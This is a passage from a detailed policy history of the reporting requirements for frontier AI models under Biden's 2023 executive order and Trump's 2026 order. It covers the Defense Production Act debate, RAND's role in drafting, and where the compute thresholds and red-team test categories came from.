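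Section 4.4 covered the screening of synthetic DNA orders. IARPA had funded research on such screening while Matheny ran the agency. The order directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, but the order did not compel DNA companies to follow it. The science office finished the framework in 2024, and the funding condition was due to start in 2025.

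### Could the Defense Production Act support this?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could get the goods and services it needed for defence. Presidents have used it to put government contracts ahead of other orders and to pay for new factories. Section 4.2 of the order cited the Act as a whole, without specifying which part gave the president power to demand reports from AI companies.

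*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the main source of legal authority was Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. This section lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey industries important to defence. It had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

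Republicans quickly attacked the choice of law. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent for Biden to use emergency powers on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for making semiconductors, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quotes Senator Mike Rounds as saying there was "not a national emergency" on AI.

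Chilson made the legal case most fully. He said the Act exists to increase production for defence, while Section 4.2 would discourage production by burdening the companies building the largest models. He also said that only Congress can make law, and that it was already considering dozens of AI bills. Finally, he described the Act as an emergency power and saw no emergency, since AI had been developing for decades and the United States led in it. The order placed no time limit on the duties, which he took as a sign that the administration saw no end to the supposed emergency.

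Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed with him and called the use of the Act illegal. "What does this have to do with defense production?" she asked, according to the transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024). She also repeated a concern from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government list of the country's most powerful AI clusters and their locations would be a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers.

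Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order in general terms. He said it balanced innovation with fairness, and reminded Republicans that witnesses they had invited to an earlier hearing had called it an important first step. His opening statement did not address the legal objections.

The administration explained most fully why it wanted the reports in September 2024, when Commerce published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and security software increasingly depend on AI. To keep these manufacturers supplied with AI, the government needed to know which companies could build the most capable models and whether it should encourage more development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against attack. Red-team results would help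 the government prepare for enemies using similar models and decide whether to invest in defences.

This reasoning is plausible for most of the information. A government that wants to put AI in military aircraft has good reason to ask who makes it and whether it works. The link to production is weakest for the tests on biological weapons and self-replication, which were obviously meant to reveal dangers to the public. Commerce connected those tests to the Act by saying the results might show a need for defence investment.

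Chilson's point about production is therefore serious. His point about emergencies is weaker, because the passage of Section 705 that Commerce relied on does not mention an emergency. His constitutional argument depends on the point about production. If Congress gave presidents this power in the Act, Biden was using a law rather than making one. In July 2024, six months before Trump revoked the order, Bullock and colleagues called the public arguments against it "legally dubious", though they thought it hard to predict how a court would rule on a lawsuit that nobody had yet brought.

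### From the first reports to revocation

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the duty. On 26 January the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said the same day that companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety results. Her description was broader than the order, since nearly all language models were trained with far less computation than the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. On 29 January the White House announced that developers now had to report their most powerful systems and their large computing clusters.

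Commerce did this without first publishing a rule. Bullock and colleagues found that, as of July, it had released no further details of what it was asking for. In an October 2024 fact sheet marking the order's first anniversary, the White House reported that companies had told Commerce about red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters. It did not name the companies or say how many there were, and Section 705 generally bars the government from publishing what they submitted.

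The rule proposed in September 2024 would have made the survey a permanent requirement. Each quarter, a company would notify Commerce of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If a company that had already filed had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

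Commerce kept the 10^26 threshold but changed some other terms. It raised the minimum speed of a cluster's links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It said that a cluster's peak speed should exclude gains from sparsity, so an owner using H100s would have needed about 100,000 chips, rather than 50,000, to reach the reporting threshold. It left biological models to a separate survey. Its definition of "company" could include universities and research centres.

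Reporting would have been a small burden for businesses of this size. Commerce estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined, and thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time.

Commerce took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not finalised the rule when Trump returned to office. He revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and 360 days after Commerce sent the survey. Three days later, he issued another order, in which he directed three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

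The revocation did not repeal Section 705. Commerce held its Section 705 power under an order Obama issued in 2012, and could have kept surveying AI companies if the new administration had wanted it to.

### Did any model cross the threshold?

Probably no model had passed the reporting threshold by September 2024. Commerce wrote then that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters.

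The last four months are less certain. Commerce's statement covered models in use, not models still in training, and the industry was building larger clusters throughout this period. A developer could have passed 10^26 operations before 20 January 2025 and reported it confidentially.

The duty had some effect even if no model crossed the threshold, because it applied to plans, and companies reported theirs. The test results they sent probably came mostly from models below the threshold, since Commerce had chosen which companies to survey based on what they were developing or planning. For that year, the government could require the leading developers to tell it what they were about to build, but it never had the chance to use that information on a generation of models clearly above the threshold.

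### The 2026 order

The Defense Production Act returned to AI policy under a Republican administration in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. The company did not want the Pentagon to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably had in mind Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts. He called that far more coercive than the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Republicans had described as overreach. He added that the order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

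A few months later the administration turned its attention to testing AI models. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Some people close to Trump wanted stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, asked for mandatory testing and approval.

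Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, but he postponed the signing indefinitely when technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each called him to object. Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI until March, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the plan.

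Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described the May draft as nearly identical to it. The important change cut the government's period of early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The process would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could find out whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, so the public might get it later.

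| | Biden's 2023 duty | Trump's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| What brings a model in? | Training compute | Hacking ability, measured by a classified process |
| Who sets the threshold? | The Commerce Secretary | The director of the National Security Agency |
| What does the government get? | Reports on plans, security and test results | Access to the model |
| When? | From the planning stage onwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
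| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and others | Hacking |
| Are large clusters covered? | Yes | No |

The 2026 order is weaker in most respects. A developer can decline to take part, and the order covers only one kind of danger. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. But officials who have a model can test it themselves, whereas under Biden's reporting duty they relied on the developer's results. The order also selects models by what they can do, which avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold.

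The drawback is that the 2026 measurements are classified, whereas anyone could read the 2023 thresholds and work out roughly which companies they affected. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. Before Trump signed the order, Google and Microsoft had agreed to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Kahn reported that the White House had also blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos when no order was in force.

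## What did RAND staff do while the order was being written?

RAND researchers helped White House officials draft the executive order. Matheny reportedly told his staff this a few days before Biden signed it, and RAND has since confirmed that its researchers contributed. It is less certain how much of the text they wrote or whether the policies were their idea, because the most serious accusation comes from a person Politico did not name.

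### Politico's report

Brendan Bordelon broke the story in Politico in mid-December 2023, about six weeks after the order was signed, under the headline "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order". He had a recording of an internal RAND meeting and had talked to an AI researcher who anonymously criticised RAND's part in the order.

The best evidence is the recording of the meeting at which, according to Politico, Matheny told employees that RAND had helped the White House with the drafting. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published in September 2024, Cruz told Matheny that he had "openly admitted" this. "Openly" overstates it, since Matheny was talking to his own staff. Cruz also paraphrased him, so it is unclear from the letter whether Matheny used the word "drafting". Still, Matheny was describing his own organisation's work to people who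 could check it. He may have exaggerated RAND's importance, as chief executives do when addressing employees, but he had no need to invent the work.

Politico also reported, according to Cruz, that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. The scientist was Jeff Alstott, the founding director of RAND's technology and security policy centre. Cruz did not say who told Politico about the drafts. If it was the anonymous researcher, the claim depends on one person's word. "Substantial" could mean a few paragraphs or most of the section.

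Besides reporting requirements, Section 4 covered critical infrastructure, DNA screening, the labelling of AI-generated images, and models whose weights anyone can download. RAND could have written about any of these. The reporting requirements are the most likely subject, because Liberty Nation, a conservative website that summarised Politico's article, specifically connected RAND with them.

Liberty Nation also quoted the anonymous researcher's main complaint, which was that RAND had gone beyond helping the administration draft and carry out its own priorities by "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions in the AI executive order". The researcher said this had turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation". The researcher apparently had no objection to outside experts writing text for officials who had already decided what they wanted.

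Other websites added to the story as they repeated it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) said that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", which goes well beyond its quotation from RAND. Liberty Nation called RAND a tech company and relayed criticism that the administration was relying mainly on RAND.

### RAND's replies

Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, told Politico in 2023 that RAND does "research and analysis on critical topics of the day" and then shares its findings and expertise with policymakers. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had also tried to play down RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

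Cruz presented the second reply, that RAND made the initial recommendations, as an attempt to minimise RAND's role. But the anonymous researcher accused RAND of exactly that. If Cruz attributed the remark correctly, RAND and its critic agreed that RAND made the initial recommendations and disagreed about whether doing so was improper. Cruz may have misattributed it, since Liberty Nation attributes very similar words to the researcher and none like them to RAND.

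In 2025 a RAND spokesperson gave Fox News a different answer, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers did "provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" at policymakers' request.

Taken literally, Matheny's 2025 statement is compatible with the recording, because it was about what he had done himself, and in the recording he was telling staff what RAND had done. Neither Cruz nor Liberty Nation attributes any of the drafts to him, and the head of a large organisation can easily leave such work to others. The statement would be false if he had edited the drafts or discussed provisions with officials, but no evidence that he did either has emerged from the recording.

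But "no role" is true only in the narrow sense that Matheny did none of the writing. He knew about the work before the order came out. He also decided how RAND would spend Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts, which were paying for research and training in the same field. Until the previous summer, he had "led White House policy on technology and national security", according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on Congress's website.

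RAND also did not answer the researcher's charge in its 2025 statement, because the wording fits two kinds of request from a policymaker. An official might ask an expert to correct the technical definitions in a paragraph, or might ask what the government should do about dangerous AI models. In the second case, the expert would be proposing the policy.

The difference has some legal importance. Federal lobbying law treats attempts to influence an executive order as lobbying, but exempts written information that an official specifically requested. Comments on a definition would fit that exemption more easily than a proposal for a new reporting regime. Even without the exemption, RAND would have had to register only if an employee spent a large enough share of their time lobbying.

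RAND's descriptions of its role became milder over time. In October 2023 Matheny reportedly talked about help with drafting, and by 2025 RAND was describing "expertise and analysis". Either description could fairly apply to a page of proposed text. By 2025 RAND had good reason to prefer the milder one, since Trump had revoked the order and the same spokesperson was stressing RAND's wish to help his administration.

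| Claim | Where it comes from | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| RAND helped the White House draft the order | Matheny on the recording, as reported by Politico | Strong |
| RAND researchers gave expertise and analysis when officials asked | RAND's spokesperson in 2025 | Strong on the help, weaker on who started it |
| RAND made the initial recommendations for some provisions | RAND's spokesperson, according to Cruz; the anonymous researcher, according to Liberty Nation | Fairly strong |
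| Alstott and colleagues supplied "substantial" drafts, mainly for Section 4 | Politico, as relayed by Cruz | Plausible, but the amount is unknown |
| Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order | RAND's spokesperson in 2025 | Plausible if it means only that he wrote none of it |
| RAND was an "influence operation" | The anonymous researcher | One person's judgement |
| RAND drafted the final documents | DailyAI's own wording | Unsupported |

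The drafts would show how much RAND wrote, and a record of meetings would help show who approached whom. Senator Cruz asked RAND for a list of its meetings with federal staff from June to November 2023, one of five requests listed in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

### Who was writing the order in the White House?

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, and Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, were among the most senior officials working on the order. Zients recalled Biden telling him that they could not "move at a normal government pace". *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the drafting followed months of meetings, with the Cabinet discussing AI at two and Biden's science advisers at another two. Biden took a close interest himself. On Thursday 26 October, he and his aides spent 70 minutes in the Oval Office, instead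 of the planned 30, going through the order and settling the final version.

Even if RAND was closely involved in Section 4, it cannot have been the source of everything in it, because some of the section came from Biden's own worries. Reed said the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second sample. Biden therefore made labeling AI-generated material a priority, and Section 4 includes it.

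The Washington Times (2024) reported that Reed called Elizabeth Kelly a "driving force" behind the order. Kelly, an aide at the White House National Economic Council who worked on financial regulation and technology, was then about to become head of the government's new AI Safety Institute. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security had taken the lead in developing national security recommendations.

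Ben Buchanan was the official with the closest connection to Matheny. He was a professor at Georgetown before joining the White House in 2021, and he became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to the Washington AI Network (2024). The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard credits him with helping to coordinate the administration's main work on AI. He also explained the reporting requirements to the public, including in Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI*, a podcast interview recorded at the White House. According to the episode summary, he sees people using AI for evil as a real threat, but not killer machines like those in the *Terminator* films. This view is quite different from the "doomsayer philosophy" that Fox News' anonymous former official ascribed to Matheny's circle.

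Buchanan already knew a lot about training compute. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he described how a small White House team understood early that computing power mattered and moved to restrict exports of advanced chips. Officials like him knew this without RAND, but they may have needed help turning the idea into definitions and thresholds for a legal document.

Alstott was well placed to give such help because he had recently done the same kind of job. He had managed research programmes at IARPA, on subjects including AI and biosecurity, and had helped lead intelligence working groups on AI, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott*, a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. In the White House, he was assistant director for technology competition and risks at the science office and director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. According to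 Liberty Nation, he and Matheny both moved to RAND in 2022.

Buchanan also served as director for technology and national security at the council, where Matheny had been coordinator for the same subjects. All three men had therefore worked in the same very small part of the government. By the summer of 2023, Matheny and Alstott were at RAND and Buchanan was the president's adviser on AI. Neither RAND nor the White House has identified who received RAND's drafts, though Buchanan is a natural guess.

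Whoever received RAND's drafts could change or discard them. A proposed executive order also normally goes to the White House budget office and then to the Justice Department, which checks its form and legality, before it reaches the president. These checks limit an outside drafter's influence, although reviewers checking whether a provision is legal may have little reason to ask where it came from.

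### How Buchanan joined the government

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported how Buchanan had got his first White House job, based on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While working in the White House, Matheny had hired Buchanan from his old think tank, CSET, and assigned him to help write the administration's AI policy.

Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The specialist usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the institution and the agency agree on how to split the cost. The agency can get a specialist without going through ordinary hiring, and the specialist has a job to go back to.

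Critics of the arrangement worry that a donor could in effect pay for a government official, because the institution it funds can cover some or all of the official's salary. The documents suggest that this did not happen with Buchanan. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it at the end of every month. If the reimbursements were complete, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his work at the White House.

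People on these assignments have to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules, which generally forbid them to work on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. The rules do not automatically extend to the employer's donors, the looser connection that troubles critics. Open Philanthropy's support for CSET and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic would therefore not by themselves have barred Buchanan from working on AI policy.

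Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. He also said that Congress had passed the act to bring people like him into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

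His reply is convincing on the legal point. The Examiner acknowledged that a connection to CSET does not mean the donors told anyone what to think, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. It added that some people think such giving still makes wealthy donors' preferences more prominent in policy debates. Buchanan's reply does not address that concern, which has little to do with whether he followed the rules.

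There is also little in the documents about the executive order. The Examiner's main example of Buchanan's influence was the restriction on chip exports to China. Matheny had left the White House a year before Buchanan became special adviser, so he did not put Buchanan in that post from inside the government. The documents do help explain why RAND had such easy access. When its researchers offered help in 2023, or officials asked for it, Buchanan was one of the most important people working on AI in the White House, and he owed his first job there to Matheny, RAND's chief executive.

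### How unusual was RAND's help?

Outsiders often help write American policy, but nobody can say exactly how often because the White House does not have to publish its drafts or name the contributors. Officials may have only weeks to write about a subject that few of them know well. A draft paragraph is more useful to them than a research report because they can put its wording into the policy.

Many outsiders besides RAND had a say in the order. Biden asked Barack Obama to consult with his team, and Obama stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, according to an NBC News report relayed by The Blaze. Boak and O'Brien described pressure from labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted the order to address harms AI was already causing. Biden also met technology executives. RAND supplied text for the order,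 whereas most of the others, as far as the published accounts show, gave opinions.

Other groups have gone at least as far as RAND. In 2024 the Daily Herald reported on a group that began as an informal supper club of technology investors and others worried about China, and later took money from Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. It helped draft and promote the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Its leader, Jacob Helberg, was preparing an executive order with associates at the time. RAND had more to lose from being accused of campaigning for a policy, because it says it does not advocate for specific policies, while Helberg's group did so openly.

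Influence can also come at the end of the process, as when technology executives called Trump in May 2026, according to Kahn. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the delay to Trump's order and its softer final wording as further evidence that such executives have "astonishing sway" over the executive branch.

Writing an early draft gives a person a less visible kind of power. Officials can rewrite anything, but people short of time tend to edit the text they have, and they may never consider an option it leaves out. This is especially true of a provision like Section 4.2, where technical details decide who has to comply. Moving the threshold for training compute by a factor of ten could bring in dozens of companies or exempt nearly all of them, even if the expert who suggests the threshold thinks of it as a technical contribution.

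Outsiders who help with an executive order also work under fewer rules than officials do. Buchanan had to follow federal ethics law at the White House. A RAND researcher who sent him a paragraph would have been subject mainly to RAND's own policies, unless the work fell under a federal contract with its own conflict rules. The public had less chance to see the exchange, too. Commerce later invited comments on its proposed reporting rule, but the White House had no duty to do so for the order. Most people learned of RAND's help only when Politico reported it, more than six weeks after the order took effect.

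## Where did the reporting requirements come from?

RAND's drafts for the White House are not public, but its staff also made public proposals to Congress. At each of four hearings between March and September 2023, Matheny or Alstott gave lawmakers a list of things the government should do about AI. Senator Cruz used the last of these lists to argue that RAND had an outsized role in writing the order. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, he wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. In the footnote to this claim, he only tells the reader to compare Alstott's testimony with the order.

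Cruz overstated the match between the testimony and Section 4 of the order, which omits one of the six recommendations and has much weaker versions of most of the others. He also picked the wrong testimony. The reporting requirements most closely match a proposal Matheny made in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order.

### What Matheny proposed

On 8 March 2023 Matheny appeared before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. His written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), lists eight actions, most of them general. He suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI, bring in private-sector experts for short periods and spend more on defence against engineered pathogens. He also proposed a forerunner of the reporting requirements, which was that officials treat the powerful hardware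 used for AI as critical infrastructure and consider requirements for tracking where it went and what people used it for. He did not say who should report or how large a computer had to be to be covered.

Six weeks later, Matheny was much more specific. On 19 April he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and he gave an example threshold for each (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He also wanted Pentagon contracts to require cloud companies to check who their customers were before letting them train large models, and to require AI developers to protect large models from theft.

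On 22 June Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reporting proposal to the House Science Committee, with a different training threshold and without mentioning the Act. He may have left out the Act because of his audience, since he told members that he was listing actions within their committee's jurisdiction (transcript in House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He added that developers should assess the risks before training a very large model, and run safety evaluations and red-team tests before releasing it.

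Alstott gave thresholds of his own in September. The numbers compare with the order's as follows.

| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, September | The order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Cluster | 1,000 AI chips | 1,000 AI chips | 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations per second |
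| Model size | 100 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | None given | At least tens of billions of parameters |

The training threshold probably changed less between April and June than it seems. If a "bit operation" counts each calculation once for every bit in the numbers used, a model trained with 16-bit numbers, a common choice, would reach the April threshold of 10^27 bit operations after about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. That is close to the 10^26 that Matheny gave in June, Alstott repeated in September and Biden's order included in October.

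The cluster thresholds are much further apart. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, is ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, and 1,000 would take nearly eight years. RAND's thresholds would therefore have covered many clusters too small to train a reportable model in a reasonable time. The order covered only clusters that could do it in about a month. Whoever chose 10^20 seems to have worked backwards from the training threshold, and may have worked at RAND, but did not take the number from RAND's testimony.

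### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023, just under six weeks before Biden signed the order. He spoke for himself rather than for RAND, but wrote that his testimony built on what Matheny had told Congress. The table compares his recommendations with the order as issued.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
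|---|---|---|
| 1. Require owners to report large computing clusters, secure them against hacking, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Section 4.2(a)(ii) made owners report clusters. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) proposed reports and identity checks for foreign cloud customers only. The order set no security standard for clusters. | Partial overall, but close on reporting |
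| 2. Require developers of powerful models to keep them secure during and after training | Sections 4.2(a)(i)(A) and (B) made developers report their security measures, but set no minimum. | Partial |
| 3. Require an independent assessment of whether a frontier model threatens national security, with the possibility of holding back unsafe models | Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) made developers report the results of red-team tests. It created no independent review and no power to stop a release. | Partial, and weak |
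| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | Section 4 has no such provision. | Absent |
| 5. Require suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to check who their customers are | Section 4.4(b) included customer screening in a framework for suppliers. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it. | Partial |
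| 6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease | Section 4.4(b) covered this through the same framework and funding condition, without a length threshold. | Partial |

The order dealt with the subjects of five of Alstott's six recommendations but carried out only part of the first. Cruz was therefore right about five of them only if "captures" means dealing with the same subject.

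Alstott's third recommendation went well beyond Biden's order. He proposed an assessment that would begin before training, continue at regular intervals and end with a review before release. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and, in answer to a question, described the result as a green or red light. The order told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological and chemical threats, but did not make developers submit their models for testing. It also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that might help people make such weapons.

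Section 4 gave companies no legal safe harbour for telling one another, or the government, about problems with their models. The closest provision was for an advisory board on AI safety and security. Experts from companies, universities and government would advise Homeland Security and the operators of critical infrastructure, including on how to respond to incidents.

The order's provisions on DNA screening were weaker than Alstott's proposal in most respects, but they also required Homeland Security to stress-test the screening systems and report the results every year, which he had not asked for.

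Most of the differences arise because Alstott wanted the government to require companies to behave in certain ways, while the order mostly required them to describe how they were behaving. The law probably explains much of this, since a power to collect information does not obviously let a president set security standards or block a product. Alstott was addressing senators, who could pass a law creating new powers. He told them that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed, and that Congress needed to create that authority.

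A RAND researcher drafting for the White House would also have had to work within existing law, so the lack of licences and mandatory security standards is poor evidence that RAND had little to do with the text.

The more important gap in Cruz's comparison is that Alstott did not recommend the main duty in Section 4.2, which is for developers to report their training runs. He wanted owners to report their clusters. Matheny had proposed in both April and June that developers report training runs.

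### Was Open Philanthropy making the same proposals?

Two days before Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act, Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer behind that month's gift to RAND, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). He proposed that the government track advanced chips and require licences to assemble large clusters of them and to develop frontier models. He also favoured strict security for these models, testing that included an independent auditor, and a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety.

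Alstott's first four recommendations have rough counterparts on this list, but the other two, on DNA, do not. In some ways Alstott's AI proposals are closer to Muehlhauser's than to the order, which included neither independent assessment nor a safe harbour. Muehlhauser's safe harbour concerned antitrust law, though, while Alstott's concerned sharing information about safety problems.

RAND probably did not get its ideas from the post. Matheny had already raised tracking AI hardware in March, and he is unlikely to have written his April proposal in the two days after Muehlhauser published. Muehlhauser also did not mention the Defense Production Act or 10^26 operations, and his example of a threshold was the amount of computing that $1 billion could buy.

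He also wrote that the opinions were his and not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas were original to him, and that experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. The post is better evidence that he and Matheny already agreed on much and were both following a wider discussion.

That discussion was busy enough by July 2023 that the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main website for debate, had a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023). Its compiler said they had not read all the sources listed.

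### The July paper on frontier AI

Some of the order's wording is closest to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal published in July 2023 for regulating the most capable AI models. Twenty-four researchers and lawyers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks wrote it, none of them from RAND. The paper recommended three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to make companies comply. The order included a version of the first two by telling NIST to write guidelines and companies to report, but it gave nobody the job of enforcing a safety standard.

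The paper and the order are most alike in how they define a dangerous model. The paper's examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, and one capable of "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has a similar example about non-experts and weapons, and almost exactly the same phrase about deception. Both also list powerful hacking. The paper's fourth example, personalised disinformation, is not on the order's list. None of the four RAND testimonies contains the phrase about deception.

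The researchers probably didn't take the phrase from Biden's order, although they could have added it while revising the version of their paper dated 7 November 2023, eight days after he signed the order. That version lists European and British efforts to give governments more information about AI but doesn't mention that the United States had just made such reporting compulsory.

The paper also uses 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues liked the simplicity of such a rule, which a developer can apply before training starts. But they did not firmly recommend it, and they suggested that the number might have to fall as training methods improved. They noted that someone could further train a freely available model just below the threshold.

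Matheny used the figure 10^26 in public a few weeks before the paper appeared, but that does not show that he came up with it. The researchers had held a workshop on an earlier draft, and the number may have circulated there or elsewhere. Alstott described it as several times more computation than any existing AI system had used, so someone looking for a round number just above what existing systems had used could easily have arrived at it independently.

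The paper's acknowledgments list Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, among dozens of others, for feedback or other input. A critic could reasonably say that the foundation's staff took part in the discussions that produced these ideas, whether or not RAND brought them to the White House. But so did Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, staff at the leading AI companies and a number of academics.

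### The White House's own list of tests

The clause on red-team tests has a much more direct ancestor. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary promises about safety, which the administration published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to test their most powerful new models for five kinds of risk:

- making it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
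- helping people find and exploit software flaws;
- using tools and interacting with other systems, including controlling physical ones;
- making copies of themselves; and
- harming society, for example through bias and discrimination.

The interim test clause in Section 4.2 covers the first four test areas listed in the July commitments, in the same order, but narrows the first to biological weapons. It leaves out the fifth. Matheny had recommended red-team tests in June, but he did not say what they should cover, and neither did Alstott in September. RAND staff may have advised on the July commitments, but the document contains no evidence of that.

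The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, to work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities with one another and with governments, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. Section 4 has a clear counterpart to each promise except the one to share information. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards "binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. So at least three months before the order, officials had settled most of what they wanted developers to test for. If RAND drafted this clause, it was probably turning an existing government document into legal language.

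### Did other experts want the same thing?

Two other witnesses testified with Alstott in September: Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at CSIS, and Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, Matheny's old think tank. The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that they agreed with Alstott on some points and had quite different priorities on others.

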